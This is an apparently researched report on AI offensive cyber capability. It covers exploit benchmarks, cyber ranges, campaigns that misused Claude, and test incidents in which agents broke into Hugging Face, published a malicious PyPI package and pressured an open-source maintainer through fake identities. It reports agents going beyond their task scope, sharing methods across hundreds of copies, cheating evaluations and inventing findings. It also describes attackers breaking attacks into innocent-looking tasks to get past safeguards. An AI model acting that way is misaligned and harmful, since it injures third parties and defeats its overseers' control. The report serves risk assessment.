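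Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gives the November figures as 48.5 per cent for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's newest security model therefore exploited about 50 per cent more flaws than its predecessor. If OpenAI counted successes as the paper did, GPT-6 Cyber exploited about 436 of the 898 flaws, compared with 239 for all the agents in the paper combined. In that case, many of the flaws that no agent exploited in May were difficult but possible to exploit.

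OpenAI reports an even larger improvement on the Linux kernel, in a project separate from ExploitGym. GPT-6 Cyber triggered 1,724 kernel flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 (55 per cent) of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 with the same testing system. BusinessToday's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown.

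The best kernel result in the May paper was GPT-5.5's 22 out of 193, or 11 per cent. This rate is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI chose a different set of flaws and may have used different kernel settings. OpenAI's comparison between its own two models is more informative. Linux's maintainers can check part of the work, because OpenAI has sent them 304 critical findings with proposed fixes.

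### How far up the ladder

ExploitGym counts only complete exploits, so an agent that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that never started. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, checks 16 capabilities separately, so it also measures partial progress. It uses 41 flaws in V8, all now fixed.

The capabilities are ranked in five levels. At the lowest, the model only has to reach the faulty code and trigger the flaw. At higher levels, it can read or change memory, first inside V8's sandbox and then outside it. At the highest, it can run any code within V8, which Cheng and colleagues compare to controlling an entire browser tab.

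Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Among Claude models, only Opus 4.6 and its successors made any progress inside the sandbox. Mythos Preview, the only model that reliably escaped it, reached the top of the ladder on 21 of the 41 flaws. The only other model on the leaderboard to reach the top did so on two flaws, using its developer's own tools instead of the benchmark's standard ones.

Mythos Preview fully exploited about half of the flaws in ExploitBench with V8's sandbox on, but only 17 of the 185 V8 flaws in ExploitGym. ExploitBench is easier because the model is given the fix, which shows where the mistake was, and gets six attempts at each flaw. In three of those attempts, it also receives messages that encourage it to keep working or warn it when it is about to run out of turns.

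The two benchmarks also use different flaws. Many of ExploitGym's V8 flaws come from automated testing, which finds crashes whether or not they are useful to an attacker. Wang and colleagues found that agents had more success with flaws that people had reported. The success rate therefore depends heavily on which flaws the researchers include, and neither benchmark measures the rate for flaws in general.

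### Firefox and smart contracts

Carlini and colleagues had already compared two Claude models on flaws in the Firefox 147 browser. Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. These are counts, not success rates, but like the benchmarks they show Mythos Preview ahead. The size of its lead varies widely by test. Its result was about 90 times that of Opus 4.6 on Firefox, about 10 times on ExploitGym, and about 6 times if every captured flag counts.

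SCONE-bench measures success in money. Anthropic developed it with MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, to test attacks on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer digital money according to fixed rules. In a simulation, the model has to find a flaw in a contract and write an exploit that steals the funds. The score is the value of the stolen money on the day real attackers exploited the same contract.

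The version that Cheng and colleagues describe contains 12 contracts. The real attacks became public after 1 January 2026, the latest training cutoff of any model tested, so the training data could not have included them. Each model had eight attempts per contract. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model.

According to Cheng and colleagues, the amount that Anthropic's models can steal has doubled every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5. This rate is a weak basis for a forecast because the test has only 12 contracts, so one additional success can change the total by millions. If the rate continued for a year, the amount would grow more than 100,000-fold. The test could not measure such growth because Mythos Preview had already exploited all 12 contracts.

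### OpenAI's tests on company software and websites

In November OpenAI also published results from two tests that more closely resemble a professional tester's work. The first, RemoteExploitBench, uses software that companies run on their servers. BusinessToday names GitLab, which stores and manages source code; PostgreSQL, a database; and Jenkins, which automates software development. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks.

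The test seems to be small. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, because it could not get an exploit to work remotely. If one failure is 5 per cent of the total, there were about 20 tasks. The result also does not measure how much better GPT-6 Cyber is than Astra, because Astra refused every task at the access level OpenAI tested.

In the other test, the model has to find flaws in websites without seeing their source code. GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3 per cent of the known flaws and Astra found 32 per cent. This measure, called recall, ignores false alarms, so a model could raise its score by reporting more doubtful findings. Recall also doesn't measure how well a model can exploit the flaws it finds.

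Both sets of results are OpenAI's own. An outside group would need the tasks and the full records of the runs to check them.

### What exploit benchmarks leave out

In ExploitGym and ExploitBench, the model starts with a flaw that somebody else has found. A real attacker may have to find one first, although they can skip that step by using an N-day, a flaw that is already public. ExploitGym's unintended exploits show that agents sometimes find a flaw on their own.

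Nobody defends ExploitGym's targets, so an agent can crash one repeatedly without alerting anyone. The benchmark also leaves out Windows, iOS and Android. Its V8 tasks run V8 alone, without Chrome's outer sandbox.

Other limits make the scores too low. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so nobody knows what the highest possible score is. The paper's main results come from one attempt per flaw, with general instructions and no special security tools. An attacker could make more attempts and use better tools.

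Developers ran some of the trials themselves. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, and all the Claude models on ExploitBench, whose creators then checked the results. Cheng and colleagues, who work with Anthropic's models, write that every model had identical prompts on ExploitGym, but the ExploitGym paper says Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. It is unclear how much the extra file helped.

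The other results in the ExploitGym paper, including GPT-5.5's, are more independent, although the paper's authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best outside evidence on Astra comes from the security lab Irregular, which tested the model in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The tasks differ from ExploitGym's, but the results support OpenAI's claim that Astra is a large improvement.

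Finally, a model may remember a flaw from its training data. ExploitGym reduces this risk by blocking web searches and having the judge reject copies of known exploits. Many of the flaws it tests also had no complete exploit widely available to copy. There is also some direct evidence that models do more than remember. Lee recognised the method behind one of Mythos Preview's V8 exploits because he had once discussed it privately with another researcher. They had dismissed it as too complicated, and nobody had published it for that flaw.

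OpenAI examined the problem more directly by testing Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39 per cent on these flaws, compared with 100 per cent on the original ExploitBench. Memorization may explain part of the drop, but the new test may also be harder, because it includes official versions of Chrome and some of its flaws may not allow an attacker to run code at all.

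GPT-5.6 Sol fell even further, from 78.5 per cent to 5.5 per cent. OpenAI attributes part of the drop to the benchmark's 300-turn limit and reports 11.5 per cent with fewer restrictions. Sol seemed fairly close to Astra on the original flaws, but Astra scored more than three times as high on the new ones. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that were not part of it.

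## Can a model carry out a whole network attack by itself?

Several models have carried out a whole attack by themselves on a simulated network that nobody was defending. Claude Mythos Preview was the first. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in its tests the model had taken over The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Exploit benchmarks such as ExploitGym stop once the agent has broken into one target. On a cyber range, the agent also has to find other machines, decide which are worth attacking and look for passwords to log in to them.

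### How The Last Ones works

The simulated network has about 20 machines in four separate sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The agent starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. It then has to complete 32 steps, ending with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

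*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an agent tries to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The agent surveys the network, exploits flaws, steals credentials and uses them to move from machine to machine. It also has to do some reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). The steps form a sequence, so one missing password can hold up all the later steps.

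AISI groups the steps into nine milestones and gives credit for partial progress. An agent that completes 16 steps scores 50 per cent, even if it never reaches the database. This makes it possible to compare models that all fail to finish. However, the score doesn't show why an agent got stuck. AISI notes that the agent may lack the skill for a particular step or be unable to keep a long plan going.

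Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. When the record of a run becomes too long for the model to read at once, a summary replaces the earlier part. The agent has standard attack tools. It receives feedback only on whether it has completed the whole task, not on partial progress. At list prices, a full run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85.

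### The results since April

| Model | Finished runs | Average steps (of 32) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | AISI, April |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | AISI, April |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | AISI, May |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | AISI, May |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | – | OpenAI |

Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in April came from the three runs it finished. It averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or about 220 in total, and the finished runs account for 96 of those. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

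AISI has published two figures for GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported the first, 2 finished runs out of 10, which AISI announced at the end of April. A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 3 out of 10. This is the current figure, although AISI does not explain the change. A difference of one run has little effect on the comparison with other models.

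The newer Mythos Preview result comes from a later checkpoint, a version of the same model saved after more development. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic's partners also received this version. The improvement from 3 to 6 finished runs could be luck. If two models each had a 45 per cent chance of finishing a run and made ten attempts, their totals would differ by at least three about a quarter of the time.

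A second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence that the newer version is stronger. It is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version never completed it, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

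Some of these scores would probably be higher with a larger token budget. McFadyen and colleagues looked at how five models' progress on The Last Ones depended on the number of tokens used. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 Codex were still improving when they reached the limit. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had stopped improving, probably because it couldn't do the remaining steps. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high average. In April AISI had expected the first version to benefit from more than 100 million tokens, but a larger budget alone may not help the newer one much.

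OpenAI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol is the highest in the table, but only one run better than the result for the newer Mythos Preview. Among open-weight models, AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, but a full run cost only about $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2.

There is less public evidence from ranges for the newest models. No post title on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 mentions a range result for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5. AISI's September post on Astra was about attacks on targets outside the model's permitted scope, not how much of a network it could take over. The Last Ones would also be a poor test of further progress, because the best models already finish it in most attempts.

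High scores also need some caution because agents may cheat, reaching the goal without doing the steps that the test is supposed to measure. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it later disclosed that agents in a routine test had acted against real people and organisations. A real attacker could still use an unexpected shortcut, unless it existed only in the test environment.

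### How quickly the ability is growing

These results cover only two ranges, too few to measure a rate of progress. For that, AISI uses a larger set of shorter tasks, each testing skills such as reverse engineering or breaking into a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and relies on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take.

AISI uses a model's successes and failures to estimate its 80 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, that the model can complete 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to succeed at four out of five similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time.

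AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, or grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year.

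The February estimate does not depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out any of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete. Software engineering is a broader skill than breaking into computers, but the similar rate makes it less likely that AISI's choice of tasks produced the trend.

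Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend, and two models released in the same month are too few to settle that.

The test had also become too easy. To find where a model's success rate drops to 80 per cent, AISI needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five. AISI therefore has a rough lower limit for these models' horizons but cannot say how much longer the tasks could get before the models start to fail. It also has few human timings for the six longest tasks, so their stated lengths are uncertain.

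AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, one-fortieth of the budget for a range. The fixed limit lets AISI compare models released at different times. It also keeps the horizons measurable, because the newest models would succeed too often without it. The horizon therefore describes progress under fixed conditions and understates what an attacker could do by paying for more tokens.

The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, longer than any of these tasks. Even with 40 times as many tokens, the newer Mythos Preview finished it in 60 per cent of attempts, below the 80 per cent success rate used for the horizon. One range is not enough to establish the model's horizon, but the result shows that solving every 12-hour puzzle does not guarantee success in a longer attack with many dependent steps.

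### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones has no active defenders and none of the defensive tools that companies often use. An agent can scan every machine, try hundreds of passwords and crash services, and nobody will disconnect it. AISI also does not lower the agent's score for actions that would set off an alarm. In July, AISI said that its ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms.

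This could change the results a lot, because a long attack is much less likely to succeed if each failure may get the agent thrown out, as in the earlier retry example. The agent also has no reason to be quiet in a range without alarms, so we can't tell from its behaviour there whether it would be careful on a network where noise could end the attack.

The search may also be easier on the range than in a real network. The range's builders arranged a path from the first machine to the last, so a skilled enough attacker can always succeed. A real company may have fixed the flaw or removed the saved password that the only path depends on. But many real networks contain mistakes their owners don't know about.

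AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and people or systems that respond during the attack. Running the same model on the same network with and without these defences would show how much they help.

### A test with defenders

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University tested agents on networks that include some defences. *AgentCyberRange* describes eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, of which 113 are decoys outside any intended attack path. The agent receives only the address of an entry point. It has two hours and 500 steps to break in and take over as many machines as possible, leaving a file on each as proof.

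Some of the networks have antivirus software or honeypots, which are fake services that attract intruders and reveal their presence. In some, another AI agent defends the network by monitoring it and reacting to suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins or noisy scans.

GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, completing an average of 31.7 per cent of the takeover tasks over three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15 per cent, excluding 12 runs that ended in refusals. When GPT-5.5 also received details of the weaknesses, it completed 46.3 per cent. The researchers did not test Mythos Preview.

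The agents could get past some defences. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file that gave an agent control of a machine, the agent could alter the file and quickly regain access. However, the agents repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs. On a real network, these signs could have led a defender to the agent.

In one defended network, GPT-5.5 broke into a reporting service, gained full control of the machine running it and found a website administrator's password in a database. From that machine it opened a tunnel (a relayed connection) into a second part of the network. There it logged in to the website with the password, exploited further flaws to take over the website's machine, and continued into a third part. It failed to find the credentials for the last target and so did not take over the whole network, but the run shows that the model could carry out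 a long attack with some defences present.

The results do not show how much the defences reduced the agents' success. Liu and colleagues report progress on each network separately, but the networks differ in layout and required techniques as well as in defences. The low overall score cannot be due to the defenders alone, because some networks had no defenders and the agents also had to deal with many decoys and a two-hour limit.

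Several failures had nothing to do with defenders. Agents wasted many steps on machines with no useful weakness. In one case they broke into a company's internal wiki but did not search it properly for credentials. Those credentials would have led them to another program's source code and a new flaw in it. A specialised penetration-testing agent failed in the same case. A large network can slow an agent down even when no one is watching, because most of what the agent finds is irrelevant.

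### Weakly and strongly defended networks

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself once it has access, and the finished runs support this. A success rate well below 100 per cent could still be enough for a criminal, who can move on to another company when an attack fails. However, the success rate on The Last Ones does not predict the rate against such companies, because the range has a known path to full control and a real network may not.

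AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks. The Fudan results give some reason to expect that agents would be noticed, because the agents tested were noisy even on monitored networks. But an alarm stops an attack only if somebody responds in time, and Mythos Preview may be better at avoiding alarms than the models in that test.

According to Epoch AI, sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks and that its release did not cause a catastrophe. This could be because real networks are much harder than cyber ranges, but it could also be because refusals stopped many attackers or because attackers had not yet learned to use the model well. The absence of a catastrophe therefore does not show how an agent would fare against a competent defender.

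## What have AI agents done to real systems?

People have used AI agents to break into companies and government agencies since at least 2025. In 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were testing also attacked real organisations without being told to. These cases involve real networks rather than the imitations used in cyber ranges, but outsiders can check only some of the details.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

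In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

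The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the group got into about one target in six. Nobody knows how many it would have broken into without Claude.

People chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The agents surveyed networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

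Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of this work. It bases the estimate on the number and pace of the requests, which at times reached several operations per second, too fast for a person. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, developing an exploit and exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

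The percentage measures how much of the work the AI did, but the campaign's decisions were much less autonomous. People decided when to move from surveying to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. A refusal at any of these points would have stopped that attack.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work or by presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the attackers therefore had to check every result carefully, and it considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is hard to see how they could have checked carefully in reviews that lasted minutes, unless they accepted many false results or left most of the checking to software.

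Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned the account, mainly because they could not verify it. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that defenders could look for in their own records. Some researchers also doubted that the campaign was much of an advance, since attackers had automated parts of their work long before language models existed. Anthropic says the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. The group built the software that connected these tools to Claude.

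### Banned accounts and later campaigns

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026) gives a better picture of how attackers usually use AI than a single campaign can. It examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their actions to the attack techniques in MITRE's catalogue. The researchers recorded 13,873 actions, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, or about 17 per account.

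Anthropic found that the most dangerous accounts stood out for how they organised the model's work, not for how sophisticated or varied their techniques were. Defenders have often judged attackers by their techniques, but those techniques reveal less about an attacker if an agent can supply them.

The 832 accounts are not a representative sample. Anthropic chose them from a larger number of banned accounts because it had enough detail about their techniques. The sample therefore probably excludes people who asked for one script and left, and it excludes attackers Anthropic did not catch. The study cannot show how common misuse is or what share of it is serious.

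Some of the results also appear in the 2026 annual data breach report by Verizon, an American telecoms company, but that doesn't make them independent evidence. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, Verizon's 2025 report had already noted that evidence of attackers using generative AI came from "the AI platforms themselves".

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes more recent cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. The company chose the most notable ones and says they are not typical. The report gives the most detail on a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group.

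The operators used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

A Microsoft report published in July 2026 supports the description of the attack in this case, but not necessarily the description of what Claude contributed to it. The report covers one of the group's methods, which used hotel wifi to spy on guests and deliver malicious software to their devices.

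Other cases involve criminals who steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for large thefts of this kind. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and accessed an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. In about 34 hours, one of them copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. These tokens let their holder into an account without a password.

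The criminals also stole their victims' access keys for AI services and used one to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Such theft is a problem for any safeguard that relies on knowing the customer, because the person using an account may not be its owner.

### Faster work or new ability?

Most of the reported misuse made familiar attacks faster and larger. Attackers sent deceptive messages, used stolen passwords and looked for machines with missing updates, as they did before AI. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that AI has changed how quickly and cheaply people can carry out attacks, but not what the attacks look like. An August industry report, summarised in Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers* (2026), also found that the techniques were often familiar, although AI was now helping attackers during live intrusions.

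It is unclear how much AI agents speed up attacks. Anthropic reports that one attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. It does not report how long a similar attack took the same attacker without AI, and skilled attackers could move quickly before AI agents existed. A better measure would compare similar groups attacking similar targets with and without an agent.

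Agents can make detection less useful by speeding up attackers' work, even when none of the individual steps is new. Until recently, when a security company learned to recognise a piece of malicious software, its makers had to spend time on a new version. That delay made detection useful, and defenders lose it when agents do the work. The Russian group had agents check whether security products recognised its software. If they did, the agents changed and rebuilt the software until the products no longer recognised it. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can, "at least in theory", get past detection faster than defenders can update it.

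There is less evidence of attackers gaining abilities that skilled people did not already have. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, mentions one exploit development case in the September report, an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic found malicious cyber activity in this period only on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none on Fable or Mythos. These cases are therefore a poor guide to what attackers could do with the models that wrote the most advanced exploits in tests.

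Sources also disagree about who gains most from AI. CSIS thinks moderately skilled attackers do. They may know enough to notice a false result but lack the staff to do all the work themselves. Anthropic puts more emphasis on the least skilled, and writes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its evidence includes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access keys to attack several victims. But Anthropic selected notable cases, which would leave out beginners who tried Claude and failed.

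A randomised trial avoids this selection problem. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND, describes one with 157 participants that ran between September 2025 and January 2026. It tested how much AI helped lower-skilled attackers with cybersecurity challenges. The improvement was not statistically significant, and participants almost never completed the harder challenges even with AI. The models may still have helped, because a trial of this size can miss a modest effect.

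RAND's view changed within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans and concluded that the AI of April 2026 made offensive skills much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. One explanation is that participants in the earlier trial had to understand and apply the model's advice, while an agent carries out the steps itself. However, the two studies measured different things. The second shows that agents can do the work, but a beginner attacking a real company would still have to choose a target, get past the developer's safeguards and recognise when the agent had invented results.

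### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known intrusion by AI agents happened during testing, with no human attacker involved. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers it uses for customers and reduced other safeguards for the tests. According to OpenAI, a research model that it never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

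The agents found passwords and access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. They combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, at least two of which were zero-days, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents ran commands on 41 servers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform. They went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

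This was the whole sequence from the accounting firm example, with an exploit, privilege escalation and lateral movement, but on a real company's network. It is stronger evidence of skill than completing a cyber range, because nobody had designed an attack path or made sure one existed.

The known harm is mainly a loss of confidentiality and the cost of the clean-up. The agents copied private data and put some of it in public datasets. They also changed one of Hugging Face's private code collections and proposed a further change, which never reached the company's products. They affected customers of two other companies as well, using one customer's account to store files and breaking into another's application. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data, although agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

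Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. He and his colleagues thought the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came to a slightly different conclusion, that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had a task that was impossible to solve as intended. They had found the correct flag another way but believed that a judge like the one described in the ExploitGym paper would reject it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge, so the attack could not improve their scores.

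Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent could publish a password or a working technique for hundreds of others to use.

Because the agents pooled their methods, the result is hard to compare with earlier tests. In a benchmark, an agent that fails at one step usually fails the task. At Hugging Face, only one of several hundred agents had to get past a step and share the method. The attack therefore shows what a large group of persistent agents could do, but gives little evidence of how likely a single agent would be to succeed. A criminal who wanted to imitate it would have to pay for many agents, though perhaps fewer than took part, since some duplicated or obstructed each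 other's work.

Some agents recognised that they were acting outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but that the goal was to find a solution. OpenAI has since put more effort into training models to avoid such behaviour.

The investigation was only partly independent. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They received more than a thousand full records of agents' work, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their task did not include checking OpenAI's own report.

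The evidence for what the agents reached comes mainly from OpenAI, but Hugging Face provides important confirmation. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with the tests. When OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

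### Three breaches in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber tests. Among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, it found six that led to a break-in at a real organisation, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, each with a different model.

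| Model | Runs | What it reached | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | Carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that ran its malicious software package, including a security company's scanner | Decided that it was in a simulation and carried on |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's internet-facing application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

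All three models were working on capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic had incorrectly told them that they had no internet access, which gave them some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. They ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions, but they did have their usual safety training.

In the second incident, which spread furthest, Mythos 5 published a package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour. Fifteen systems ran the package, including one at a security company that routinely checks new packages. The package stole credentials from that system. Mythos 5 had no prior information about the company but used the credentials to get further into its infrastructure.

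Anthropic says that the models used only basic techniques against the three organisations, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. Someone with modest skills could have done much the same, so the incidents are evidence of weak security at the targets as much as of Claude's ability. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

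Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate depends on how many runs had an internet connection and how many challenges resembled something online, so it is not the probability that an agent will attack a real company. In one incident, the challenge's invented company shared its name with a real website, and four of the six runs attacked the real company.

### AISI's runs on the open internet

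AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber range challenge with seven models in July. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten runs, agents went beyond their task and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs.

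The nine runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files meant to make them, or their AI coding tools, run harmful code. One person suspected an attack and opened the code in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

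Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. The test conditions explain some of this behavior. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But agents behaved the same way in other runs, when they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real.

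A second testing organisation reported further cases on the same day, 4 August. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), some of the attempts the two testers reported compromised outside systems.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

The misuse reports are the only direct evidence here of what people with bad intentions do with AI, but the companies that publish them have an interest in how readers interpret them. A report on a campaign that the company stopped can make its model look powerful and its staff look vigilant. Anthropic also sees only what happens on Claude, so it may overestimate how much an attack depended on Claude if the attacker also used other tools.

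The test incidents are the better evidence for the basic claim that an agent can break into a real company without human direction. Companies had less to gain from publishing these incidents, which revealed serious mistakes of their own. The incidents also left traces at organisations that had no part in the tests, including Hugging Face, PyPI and GitHub, the code-hosting site where AISI's agents posted their malicious code.

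These incidents are less useful for estimating the danger from criminals. The agents attacked whatever seemed likely to help with a test, and some stopped or hesitated when a target appeared to be real. A criminal would choose targets for their value and want the agent to continue. But most criminals could not have used the same systems. OpenAI's research model was never on sale, and the tests ran without the safeguards that ordinary customers face. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did, but it has not published a test of this.

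The incidents also provide mixed evidence on whether a real defender would notice an agent in time, which tests on undefended cyber ranges cannot show. PyPI's systems removed the malicious package within about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. The open-source maintainer stopped an attack before it did any damage. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion only after the agents had taken private code and data.

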